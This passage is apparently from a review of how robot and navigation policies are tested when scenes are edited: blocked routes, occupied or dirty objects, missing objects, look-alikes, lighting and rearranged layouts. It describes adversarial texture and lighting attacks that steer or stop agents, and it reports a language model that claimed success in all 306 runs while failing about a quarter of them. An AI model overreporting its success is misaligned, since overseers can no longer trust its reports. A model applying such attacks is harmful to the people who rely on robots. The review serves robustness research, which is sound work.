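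Many real obstacles are temporary, and a detour around them may be the wrong response. Suppose the robot in the example house moves at 0.5 m per second and finds a person standing in the doorway between the living room and the kitchen. From there, the bedroom route is 15 m and takes 30 seconds, while the direct route is 3 m and takes 6 seconds. Waiting is faster if the person moves within 24 seconds.

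*OSCAR* (2026) builds a navigator around this choice. It uses records of past encounters to estimate how likely each kind of obstacle is to remain after a given time. The simulated tests covered three maps, including a warehouse with long detours and a grid with short ones, and blocked 2%, 5% or 10% of the connections at any time. The navigator performed close to an idealised "oracle" in all nine combinations. The paper reports that the navigator finished 12% of its episodes within three times the obstacle-free travel time, compared with 3% for a robot that always rerouted. Both figures are low, so the blockages caused long delays either way. The simulator saves the kind, position and timing of each obstacle so that researchers can recreate the scenario around a real robot.

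A robot also needs to notice when a route opens again. If it marks a door as locked and never checks again, it will keep taking a longer route even after the door is unlocked. *OpenNavMap* (2026) blocked an important corridor in each of three simulated environments for the first two of five mapping sessions, then removed the obstacle. After each session, a program searched the robot's map for a path to the goal. In an office and a maze, it found a path in three of the five sessions, and the route came back once the obstacle was gone. This tests whether the map recovers, but not whether a robot would then drive through the corridor.

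A more basic difficulty with real-robot tests of route-following is that the baseline success rate can be very low. In the ten real scenes of *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, one navigator that used only colour images succeeded in 22% of trials, down from 61% in simulation. A system with separate levels for choosing waypoints and controlling movement reached 51%. From a baseline of 22%, even a serious weakness could cause only a small drop in success, so testers would do better to start with routes that the robot completes reliably.

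### Objects that are occupied, used or dirty

Edits to objects often change something that the instruction takes for granted. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DynAfford, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. In about half of the tasks, everything is ready for use. In the rest, the instruction doesn't mention that a microwave is already running, that someone has used the pan or plate, or that a cloth is dirty. The researchers kept only tasks that a conventional planning program could still solve.

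Some of these changes stretch the idea of an affordance because they leave the action possible. A robot cannot put a mug into a microwave that is in use, but it can put a dirty cloth into a drawer. DynAfford counts putting the dirty cloth away as a failure because the robot is supposed to wash it first. A robot that fails in this way may have seen the dirt and followed its instruction exactly, so the tester should report such cases separately from those in which the action was impossible.

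CAPEAM, the strongest existing agent in the comparison, completed 37.05% of ordinary tasks in unfamiliar rooms and 1.41% of edited ones, even though the researchers had given it the correct subgoals. FILM, another agent trained on household tasks, fell from 16.7% to 1.8%. LLM-Planner, which uses a language model to write its plans, fell from 4.8% to zero.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because tasks with appliances make up half of the ordinary trials in unfamiliar rooms but only about a third of the edited ones. The 493 edited trials are also far from independent, since they come from just 101 demonstrations, each with several wordings of the instruction, in the same four rooms as the ordinary trials. Still, CAPEAM succeeded in only about seven of the edited trials, and the different mix of tasks is unlikely to explain that.

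Chen and colleagues also built an add-on, ADAPT, that checks an object before the agent uses it. A vision-language model compares the current view with one picture of the object in a usable state and one in an unusable state. If the object looks unusable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning, and the agent then returns to its original plan. The add-on raised FILM's success rate on the edited tasks from 1.8% to 10.8% and CAPEAM's from 1.4% to 3.7%.

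The check can also cause failures. In one ordinary task, the microwave was half out of view and ADAPT classed it as not visible. The agent turned away, mistook a dishwasher for the microwave, waited for it to become free and then tried to open it. CAPEAM without the add-on completed the same task.

To find out how much depends on perception, Chen and colleagues compared ADAPT with a set of rules given every object's true state by the simulator. The rules succeeded in 46.15% of trials, ADAPT in 27.69% and plain CAPEAM in 6.15%. The researchers infer that the main difficulty is recognising states from images, rather than planning. But the rules failed more than half the time even with the true states, so perception can't be the whole problem. These rates don't match the benchmark's main results for edited tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why. They would fit a subset of 65 trials, with 30,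 18 and 4 successes.

### Plans that depend on what the robot sees

DynAfford's agents can also fail because they get lost or can't reach the microwave. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) removes these causes of failure. The command "find mug" puts the agent in front of the mug, and the simulator handles grasping, so the agent only has to choose the next action.

The benchmark has 108 task instances of 12 types, and the right plan for an instruction depends on the state of the room. One instruction is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may start clean or dirty, and empty or full. If it is dirty, the agent has to wash it first, which means clearing the sink if the sink is full. The researchers included each instance only after a program with complete knowledge of the scene had solved it.

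At each turn, the model under test writes a plan for the rest of the task, but the simulator carries out only the first action. The model then receives pictures from before and after the action, and a note on whether the action succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 76.5% of the tasks with pictures and 36.1% without them. GPT-5.2 completed 71.3% with pictures and 25.0% without. The tasks the models solved without pictures were probably ones where the obvious plan happened to work or trial and error was enough.

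Some of the failures came from misreading the scene. GPT-4o, for example, mistook a reflection for flames and concluded that the pan was on fire and the stove was therefore on. Its next steps might have made sense if it had been right about the scene, so it helps to read a model's description of the scene before attributing a failure to its planning.

### Objects that are missing

Removing an object that the task needs can make the task impossible. The robot should then say so, as it should when both kitchen doors are locked. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models recognise when a task has become impossible. Each model received an instruction and a written list of the objects in the scene, and had to state the goal formally for a planner. One type of edit deleted an object that the task needed. Another replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated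 scene, so that a model might have to put soap in a washing machine in a room with only a table and a plate. The correct answer in both cases was an empty goal.

The full set has 2,574 samples, including some that change the instruction or the names of objects, and the researchers ran it on 12 models. One measure is the share of missing objects that a model still mentions in its answer. For tasks from the VirtualHome simulator, this share ranged from 8% to 55% when a needed object was removed, and from 20% to 71% when the scene was unrelated. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate in both cases. Rates were lower for tasks from BEHAVIOR, another simulator, whose instructions describe the required actions more directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned none of the missing objects in BEHAVIOR tasks with an unrelated scene.

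An answer that mentions no missing objects can still be wrong. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have one, set the goal of turning on the shower. Another correctly noted that there was no cat to pick up, then decided to pick up a pair of trousers. Neither error is included in the measure of invented objects, because the shower and the trousers were in the scene. A tester who removes an object should therefore check both whether the robot refers to it and what the robot does instead.

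HEAL has clear limits as a test of robots. The models read lists rather than camera images, and no robot carried out the plans. HEAL also treats each list as complete, whereas a real robot that sees no washing machine in the bathroom might sensibly look in the next room.

### Replanning after a failed action

These poor results seem to conflict with an observation in *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026). In that study, four language models controlled a simulated robot that put objects on a shelf and then swapped a mug and a cube. When an action failed, for example because the robot tried to put something in an occupied place or pick up an object while holding another, the models tended to make a new plan without human help.

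The conditions were much easier than in DynAfford or AsgardBench. The models received the names and locations of nearby objects from the simulator, so they didn't have to interpret images. When a placement failed, the software reported which condition they had violated. Shaji and colleagues didn't count how often the models recovered, but they note that recovery could take several failed attempts. The models also overreported their success. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 runs but completed the swap in 75.5% of them, so about 75 of the reports were false.

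AsgardBench shows more precisely how much the feedback matters, because Tupini and colleagues varied it. In one condition, the model heard nothing about whether its actions worked. In the standard condition, it learned only whether they succeeded or failed. In a third, it also learned why they failed, for example that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. Three models had these success rates:

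| Model | Pictures | No feedback | Success or failure only | Reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | 55.2% | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | No | 14.2% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Yes | 26.9% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No | 8.3% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 21.3% | 23.4% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% |

With pictures as input, Kimi-K2.5 gained about 14 percentage points from feedback on whether its actions had worked. Adding the reasons for failures brought no further gain, apparently because it could infer them from the pictures. GPT-4o gained little from the success-or-failure feedback alone but 18 points from the reasons, which suggests that it often couldn't identify the problem from the pictures.

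Qwen3-VL is the clearest case of feedback hiding poor perception. Once it received reasons, it did about as well without images as with them. It scored three points higher without them, but that is only about three tasks out of 108, too few to conclude that the images made it worse. A tester who always supplied reasons could miss the model's poor perception, and running the test once without images is an easy way to check for it.

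A plan can fail even when the agent gets accurate feedback. In one DynAfford task, CAPEAM tried to open a microwave that was in use. The action failed, and the agent began turning right and left repeatedly. The microwave became free in the meantime, but the agent had no memory of the failed action and never retried it. The trial failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, the agent stored the postponed action, checked the microwave at intervals and finished the task in 206 steps.

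A model may also ignore part of the feedback it receives. Chakraborty and colleagues let three of the smaller models they tested correct their answers. When the scene had nothing to do with the task, Qwen-14B at first mentioned 71% of the missing objects. This fell to 55% after general guidance and to 42% after feedback that named the objects it had invented.

Other edits never trigger a failure message. A robot can fry an egg in a dirty pan or turn on a shower instead of a washing machine, and each action will succeed. To detect these mistakes, the tester has to check the final state of the room rather than rely on the robot's action log or report.

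Feedback can also come too late. A robot that tries a locked door loses only a little time, but if it puts a glass on a broken shelf and the glass breaks, replanning can't fix it. For such edits, the tester can make the damage visible before the robot acts and count the first attempt as a failure, even if the robot replans perfectly afterwards.

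## Changed textures, lighting and look-alike objects

An appearance edit leaves every action possible, so it tests recognition. But the edit can go too far, since a robot that relies on a camera can't find a cup in complete darkness. A simple check for this is to show people the robot's camera images and ask them to point out the target.

Ordinary appearance edits are changes that could happen in any home, such as a new colour, a weaker bulb or a second cup. Testers don't choose them for their effect on a particular robot. In an optimised edit, a program adjusts the pattern on an object, such as a cup, until it misleads one particular policy. The cup may look blotchy, but most people would still recognise it.

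Ordinary edits show how well a robot copes with everyday variety, while optimised edits show how badly a change of appearance could mislead it. An optimised edit needs its own control, a random pattern of the same strength. If the random pattern causes just as many failures, the robot is bad at handling unfamiliar surfaces in general, and optimising the pattern did not make it fail more often.

Early tests of robots' vision mostly altered the camera image instead of the room. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried seven visual changes in 2021, but only low light imitates a change in the surroundings. Low light cut their coordinate-following agent's success rate from 99% to 94% and their object-seeking agent's from 31% to 11%.

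Many recent tests still alter the image rather than the scene. *NavTrust* (2026) corrupts the colour and depth images given to seven navigation methods, and *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) darkens the finished images given to two agents by about 80%. Editing images is quick, but darkening them only approximates a dim lamp, which also changes the shadows and reflections in a room.

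### Computing a misleading pattern

The search for an optimised pattern starts with a limit. Let *X* be the set of appearances that the tester allows, for example every pattern that changes no colour by more than a fixed amount. Let *W*(*x*, *v*) be the probability that the policy takes a wrong action when it sees appearance *x* from viewpoint *v*. The program looks for the *x* in *X* that maximises the average over *K* viewpoints:

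(1/*K*) Σ *W*(*x*, *v*ₖ)

An adversarial edit can aim to cause any incorrect action, or one particular action that an attacker wants, such as stopping in the hall. If the program searching for edits has full access to the robot's model, it can calculate how a small change of colour would affect the robot's action. Without access, it has to try different appearances and record what the robot does.

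The success rate is averaged over viewpoints because the robot moves. An attacker can fool a program that sorts photographs with a pattern that works in one image, but a robot crossing a kitchen sees the cup from many distances and angles, sometimes in shadow or partly hidden. Suppose one pattern misleads the robot 90% of the time from the doorway but only 5% of the time from each of nine other places, for an average of 13.5%. A pattern that works 40% of the time from each of the ten places is much worse for the robot, even though the first pattern works better in a photograph taken from the doorway.

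Movement causes two further difficulties for an attacker. The robot can often recover from a single wrong action, so the pattern may have to mislead it several times. The pattern also affects where the robot goes, and so what it sees next, which means the attacker can't know in advance which viewpoints to design the pattern for.

### Textures computed with full access to the model

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* applied this approach in 2020 to agents that walk through a simulated home and answer a question about it. The researchers changed the textures of objects in the views that most influenced the answer, whether or not the question mentioned them. When asked which room held the chessboard, the agent relied on nearby things such as a sofa and a laptop, so the researchers changed those objects' textures.

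The main agent's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 6.2% when it started ten steps from its target, and from 39.9% to 3.4% when it started fifty steps away. Other patterns made agents stop too early. In the fifty-step trials, the main agent ended up about 46% further from its target than without the edit.

The attackers needed full access to the agent and a 3D model of the home, but the patterns didn't depend closely on one question or route. In a test with 99 questions, the pattern reduced accuracy from 51.4% to 6.1%. Accuracy was still only 10.2% when the researchers asked a different question about the same object, and 8.2% when they moved the starting point.

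The patterns also worked against three other agents, lowering their accuracy from 48–50% to 6–8%. But these agents were similar to the first, differing, for example, in their type of memory or image network. The effect was weaker when the researchers rendered the same edited homes with the benchmark's original graphics software, and they left tests in real rooms to future work.

A comparison with random noise suggests that the arrangement of the pattern mattered. On 110 questions, the agent answered 22.1% correctly when the objects carried heavy random noise and 5.7% when they carried a computed pattern, even though the noise was much stronger. Still, 22.1% is low, so the agent probably also had some trouble with strange surfaces in general.

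The researchers also compared texture changes with shape changes, under the same limit on how much the image could change. Texture changes did more harm to the agent, which scored 4.3% with altered textures and 27.1% with altered shapes. People asked to identify the altered objects had more trouble with shape changes. They were right 83.3% of the time with new textures and 32.7% of the time with new shapes. The two tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the human result is a useful check on the texture edits because most people could still tell what the objects were.

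In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to steer an agent with the pattern on a single piece of furniture. They used HAMT, one of the two agents in the blocked-route tests. The attacker had HAMT's weights and a 3D model of the building, but didn't know the agent's instruction or its route to the furniture. The researchers therefore computed each pattern on one set of routes and tested it on other routes in the same building, with new instructions.

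They designed one kind of pattern to make the agent stop at the furniture, and another to send it along a route of the attacker's choosing. They tested both on R2R and on RxR, a similar set of tasks with longer routes and instructions:

| Outcome | R2R, plain furniture | R2R, patterned | RxR, plain furniture | RxR, patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop pattern: agent stops at once | 1.0% | 76.0% | 14.2% | 25.2% |
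| Route pattern: agent ends at the attacker's destination | 3.7% | 21.6% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| Route pattern: agent reaches its own goal | 82.4% | 53.9% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

The stop pattern worked much less well on RxR. Yang and colleagues think this is because training on RxR's long routes had made HAMT less likely to stop after only a few steps. Another RxR result supports this explanation. With the route pattern, the agent passed through the attacker's destination in 78.7% of trials, compared with 35.4% without it, but it usually kept walking.

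On R2R, the route pattern lowered the agent's success rate by 29 percentage points but raised the rate at which it reached the attacker's destination by only 18 points. In the other cases, the agent evidently got lost. A sofa with a random pattern might have confused it too, but the main comparison doesn't include one. A random pattern seems much less likely to raise the rate of immediate stops from 1% to 76%.

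The attack in this study succeeded more often when the researchers computed the route pattern from more viewpoints. The agent ended at the attacker's destination in 4.1% of trials with one viewpoint, 12.2% with two and 19.0% with three. Running the search for longer raised the rate to 26.5%, so the main result of 21.6% understates how often this kind of edit can succeed. Whether the instruction mentioned the patterned object made no detectable difference.

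Yang and colleagues tested only one agent, and only in simulation. For object handling, there is evidence from real robots. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed textures for the objects that a robot arm had to pick up, again with full access to the model. In simulation, these textures raised the failure rate of the policy π0.5 from 2.8% to 69.3%. Plain recolouring, which the researchers tried on two other policies, raised failure rates by less than nine percentage points.

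Textures transferred better between closely related models. Textures computed for π0 made its successor, π0.5, fail in 49% to 58% of trials, depending on the group of tasks. Textures computed for OpenVLA, which has a different design, made π0.5 fail in 28% to 37%.

Chen and colleagues then 3D-printed the patterned objects and tested them on a real arm, which failed in about 67% of trials. Flat patches, an older method, caused failures in 41% to 51%. In simulation, the patches had caused failures every time under the original conditions, but only 67% of the time when the camera angle changed and 63% when the object turned. The printed texture may have held up better because it covers the whole object and so still faces the camera after the object turns.

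### Strange patterns and ordinary lamps

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* that patterns like these hardly ever occur in homes, so the failures have little practical relevance. How strong this objection is depends on the purpose of the test. The rarity of such patterns is no protection against someone who wants to stop a delivery robot, because they can print one and bring it along. But a family that wants to know whether its robot will fetch the right cup learns little from a computed texture. The objection seems right for that purpose, and the tester should use changes that do occur in homes.

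Li and colleagues changed the lighting in a simulated home while two related navigation agents, SPOC and FLaRe, tried to find an object, fetch one or visit every room. One method searched for the steady brightness that most disrupted the agent. A second kept that brightness but switched the light off and on during the trial whenever this would turn the agent further away from its target.

The researchers compared these methods with a single brightness drawn at random, and with wall textures that they optimised without access to the model. The table gives the share of originally successful trials that then failed:

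| Agent and task | Random brightness | Searched wall texture | Searched brightness | Searched brightness and switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23% | 55% | 60% | 96% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 24% | 51% | 52% | 71% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12% | 38% | 47% | 53% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17% | 54% | 69% | 94% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15% | 46% | 57% | 75% |

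The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must control the light, know where the target is, read the agent's position and heading, and run the same trial repeatedly. For the switching method, the attacker must also find out what the agent would do next with the light on and with it off before choosing. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot in a real house can't be returned to an earlier state to try both. Li and colleagues searched for a separate brightness for each agent and trial. They didn't test whether a setting that misled one agent would mislead the other, or whether the attacks work in a real room.

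The figures may also overstate the effect of light. The search tries many lighting settings and counts the trial as a failure if the agent fails under any of them. If an agent fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to light, twenty attempts will produce at least one failure in 64% of trials. SPOC's results in unedited scenes do seem to vary from run to run, since its object search had 200 trials and the exact figures of 23.23% and 60.38% can't both be shares of the same number of original successes.

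A preliminary test supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues ran SPOC's object search at 21 fixed brightness levels, from 0 to 2 on the simulator's scale, and its success rate varied by only about ten percentage points, with no steady trend. Perhaps different trials fail at different brightness levels and the effects average out, or perhaps many of the failures were due to chance. Rerunning each trial the same number of times with the light unchanged would distinguish between these explanations.

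The highest failure rate under switching also came from lighting that few homes have. With at most three switches per trial, SPOC's failure rate in the object search rose only from 60% to 65%, and FLaRe's hardly changed. SPOC's rate reached 96% only with unlimited switching. Switching equally often at random moments produced an 86% failure rate, so most of the increase came from the flickering itself rather than its timing. The results for a single random brightness are more relevant to households, though even these include some trials that would have failed on a second attempt anyway.

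### Which physical changes hurt most

*RoboStressBench* sorts visual difficulties by the four physical factors that determine what a camera records: surface material, camera viewpoint, lighting and object geometry. Each factor has three to five subtypes. Material, for example, includes transparent objects, mirror-like reflections and busy patterns. The scheme covers more than appearance edits, because changing the viewpoint moves the camera and many geometry changes are layout edits.

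The benchmark has 7,183 examples, each with a question about an image or a request to mark something in it. The researchers selected 2,927 from existing datasets, collected 1,660 from the internet or with their own cameras, and made 2,596 by editing ordinary images. They made the edits with an image generator, specifying which factor to change and what to leave alone. People then checked that the intended difficulty was visible, the task still made sense and the answer was still correct.

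After the images were edited, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL family of models, and from 64.3% to 40.1% for the newer Qwen3.6. InternVL3.5's accuracy barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.9%, but it was already too low to fall much. Image generators can also leave small flaws, which may account for part of the drop. A tester could estimate this effect by measuring accuracy after the generator makes a harmless change of similar size.

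The published scores for separate difficulties cover all the images, whether edited or not. These are some of them for three models:

| Difficulty | Factor | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked objects | Geometry | 27.1% | 21.8% | 27.3% |
| Bent or folded objects | Geometry | 38.0% | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Mirror-like reflections | Material | 45.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
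| Clutter | Geometry | 45.8% | 33.1% | 31.1% |
| Whole scene too dark | Lighting | 55.3% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Transparent objects | Material | 60.7% | 39.1% | 45.7% |
| Whole scene too bright | Lighting | 61.8% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Busy patterns | Material | 64.6% | 58.8% | 51.8% |
| All examples | | 58.1% | 46.2% | 44.8% |

Scores are lowest for geometry and, among changes that affect only appearance, for reflections. Busy patterns, the closest category here to a strange texture, have above-average scores. But the scores don't measure how much each difficulty reduced performance, and the tasks differ between rows. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got 92.9% on planning questions and 42.5% on marking a target, so a difficulty with many marking tasks would have low scores even if it did no harm. This may partly explain the low scores for stacked objects.

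The effect of a factor also depended on the task. Geometry hurt most when models had to locate things, while material or viewpoint hurt several models more on planning questions. All the models date from early 2026 or before. The researchers limited every answer to 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, which may have held back models that reason at length. They also used single still images, whereas a robot that sees a confusing reflection can move its head and look again.

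### Look-alike objects

Homes contain many similar objects, so adding a look-alike to a scene is a realistic edit. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested simulated tabletop policies with an extra object that shared one property with the target: its category, colour, shape or use. Five policies, including π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, had baseline success rates of 97% to 99%. With an object of the same colour nearby, they succeeded in 92% to 95% of trials. An object of the same category lowered success rates the most, reducing OpenVLA-OFT's to 80%.

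In these tests the target was still in its familiar place, so a policy that ignored appearance and always reached for the same spot would also have passed. When the researchers moved the target and put another object in its old place, the success rates of the same five policies fell to between 4% and 22%. This edit changes the layout as well as the appearance of the scene, and the result suggests that the earlier successes depended a lot on the target's position. To find out whether a robot can tell two cups apart, a tester therefore has to put both of them in unfamiliar places.

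*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes two such tests. In the first, the researchers replaced a red apple with a red block in the same spot. This made the task impossible, so the correct response was to leave the block alone. π0.5 did so in 85% of trials, but other policies often grasped the block, either because it looked like the apple or because it was where the apple had been. In the second, the robot had to clear crumpled napkins and cans from a desk but leave computer mice and mugs. The researchers used only new layouts so that policies could not succeed by repeating learned movements, and π0.5 did not avoid the wrong objects as it had in the first test.

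An extra object can also cause failures unrelated to its appearance. *Distracted Robot* (2025) sorted the failures of several policies in cluttered scenes by stage. Some of the trials in which the gripper never reached the target ended with the robot grasping the wrong object, and others ended in a collision. A suitable control edit replaces the look-alike with an object of the same size, in the same place, that looks nothing like the target. If the robot knocks into a grey box as often as it grasps the wrong cup, the tester has learned more about how the robot moves than about how it recognizes objects.

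## Moved targets and rearranged rooms

Layout edits can expose a policy that always reaches for the same spot. Testers can choose between five kinds:

| Edit | What it tests | What can confuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the target | Whether the robot finds the object before grasping | The new spot may be awkward to reach |
| Move the destination | Whether it finds the place to put the object | A failed grasp ends the trial too early |
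| Swap the target with another object | Whether it goes to the object or to the usual place | Two objects move at once |
| Add unrelated objects | Whether it ignores clutter | The arm may hit them, or they may hide the target |
| Rearrange furniture | Localisation and route planning | The route may become longer or blocked |

Swapping the target with another object usually gives the clearest result. If the robot returns to the target's old place, it picks up the wrong object, which is hard to mistake for a missed grasp. If the target had moved to an empty spot instead, the robot would close its gripper on nothing, and the tester would have to study the arm's path to tell the two errors apart. A swap is also unlikely to put the target out of reach, because both places held an object before the edit.

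Moving a target very slightly tests little, because a policy can succeed without using the camera. If the gripper opens 2 cm wider than a cup, a policy that always closes the gripper at the cup's average training position will succeed whenever the cup is within 1 cm of that position. If training covered a wide area, a larger move within that area tests whether the policy uses the camera to locate the cup, but not whether it can handle positions outside the area.

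### The LIBERO tasks

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO. It has 130 simulated tasks in five suites, according to RoboVerse, a simulation platform that includes them. Researchers commonly test vision-language-action models on four suites of ten tasks each:

- **Spatial:** The robot puts a black bowl on a plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as on the stove, next to a cookie box or in a drawer.
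- **Object:** The robot puts a named grocery item, such as butter or ketchup, in a basket.
- **Goal:** The scene stays the same, but the instruction changes. The robot may have to open a drawer, turn on the stove or put a wine bottle on a rack.
- **LIBERO-10, or Long:** Most tasks have several steps, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

The standard test repeats the training tasks, with the objects in almost the same positions. In three of the suites, a policy can usually succeed without the instruction, because each scene goes with only one task and the image alone is enough to identify it. *LangForce* (2026) trained one policy with instructions and one without. The policy without instructions succeeded in 90.2% of Spatial trials (compared with 97.8% for the other policy), 99.6% of Object trials (98.8%) and 86.0% of Long trials (92.0%). In Goal, where the image isn't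 enough to identify the task, it succeeded in only 9.8% of trials.

### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argued that high LIBERO scores came from memorised movements. Their modified tasks change the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal, or the background setting. New positions had to be physically possible and consistent with the task. The researchers tested three policies, with 50 trials per task. These are the success rates before and after the objects moved:

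| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98% → 0% | 99% → 0% | 98% → 0% | 93% → 0% |
| π0 | 97% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 92% → 0% | 82% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 98% → 20% | 98% → 17% | 97% → 38% | 93% → 8% |

The paper gives π0's Object average as zero, but its per-task results show 10% success on two tasks. New colours, textures and sizes lowered success far less, leaving average rates between 79% and 98%.

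The averages for π0.5 combine tasks it usually completed with tasks it rarely or never did. In the Goal suite, it succeeded in 88% to 98% of trials on four tasks and in none on the other six. In Spatial, it scored 98% and 90% on two tasks and no more than 12% on any other. Without knowing how far the objects were moved, it is hard to tell whether π0.5 located them in the tasks it completed or whether the moves in those tasks were too small to matter.

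How far an object is moved clearly matters. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects progressively further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 units, and that of π0.5 beyond 0.4. The units are probably metres, which would make these distances 20 and 40 cm.

The evidence for memorisation comes as much from the arm's behaviour as from the scores. Zhou and colleagues replaced the target with an unrelated object, moved it, removed it, or replaced the instruction with nonsense, and the arm followed nearly the same path each time. When asked for salad dressing, it picked up a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". The researchers present these as example runs and don't count how often each policy behaved this way.

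### LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested more policies on a wider range of changes. Starting from the 40 tasks in the four suites, they generated 500 variants for each suite and each of seven kinds of change, or 14,000 in total. They discarded variants that all or most of their test policies could solve and balanced the rest, which left 10,030:

- 1,525 change the object layout.
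- 1,599 change the camera viewpoint.
- 1,550 change the arm's starting pose.
- 1,537 reword the instruction.
- 1,142 change the lighting.
- 1,076 change the textures of the background or work surface.
- 1,601 blur or fog the camera image.

Only the layout, lighting and texture changes are scene edits. There are 312 layout variants in Spatial, 425 in Object, 403 in Goal and 385 in Long. Some add objects from a set of 416 that the original tasks don't use. Others move and rotate the target at random but keep any relation that the instruction depends on, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" stays next to it.

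The table gives success rates for eight policies, with their scores on the original tasks for comparison:

| Policy | Original | Layout | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 28.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 74.2% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 68.9% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
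| π0-Fast | 85.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.0% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 62.1% | 2.2% | 37.0% | 65.1% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 12.8% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 41.6% | 43.7% | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 31.9% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 74.2% | 55.2% | 31.2% | 77.6% | 88.4% | 91.6% | 73.5% |

Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose lowered most policies' scores more than layout edits did. UniVLA was an exception and scored higher with a new starting pose than with a new layout. Discarding the easy variants lowered scores somewhat, but the effect on layout scores was small. OpenVLA-OFT's layout score fell from 77.1% to 74.2%.

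Fei and colleagues tested the effects of moving targets and adding objects separately on π0, π0-Fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA. Moving the targets lowered success rates a lot, while adding objects lowered them only slightly. They conclude that policies learn where a target is rather than what it is. The added objects still caused some failures. In one, the policy mistook an added object for the plate, and in another, the arm collided with an added object.

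A single layout score that mixes clutter and displacement can therefore make a policy look better at finding moved objects than it is. This probably helps explain why π0 scored 68.9% here but almost zero after the position changes in LIBERO-PRO. Limits on displacement may be another reason. A bowl that has to stay next to the cookie box can't go far unless the box moves too. π0's layout score was 89.1% in Spatial, where instructions name such relations, but 44.7% in Goal.

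*LIBERO-Plus* also combines changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each pair. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.8% of trials with a new layout, 85.8% with a new background and 57.0% with both. If the two effects had multiplied, the success rate with both would have been about 63%. The paper reports such a shortfall, larger than chance would explain, for 12 of 15 pairs, so testing one change at a time may make a policy look more robust than it is.

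As in the simulations, changing the layout lowered success in a small test with a real robot that picked up cookies. Its success rate fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. But the scores at each severity level come in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests only five trials per level, too few to measure the drop precisely.

Newer policies still have trouble with layout changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a policy that separates what to handle from where it is. Rewording the instruction didn't lower its score of 88.6%, but layout edits reduced it to 67.3%.

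### Testing the memorisation claim

A robot that fails after a tester moves its target has not necessarily memorised anything. There are at least three other explanations, and they predict different movements:

| Explanation | What the arm should do | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised place | Go to the old place, whatever is there now | Remove the target |
| Too few training positions | Head for the new place but grasp badly, especially after large moves | Train with more positions |
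| Poor depth perception | Head in the right direction but stop short or go too far | Supply the true distance |
| Limited reach | Stretch towards the target and stop, or collide | Have another controller use the same arm |

Where the gripper first closes distinguishes most of these cases. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded this location for six policies on five tasks from the Object suite. After they swapped the target with another object, five policies almost always closed the gripper where the target had been. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved target in 42 of 200 trials. Poor depth perception, limited reach or clumsy grasping wouldn't make an arm go so consistently to the target's old location.

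Too few training positions may still be the underlying cause of the memorisation. If the butter always stood in one spot during training, a policy could learn to go to that spot without learning to find the butter.

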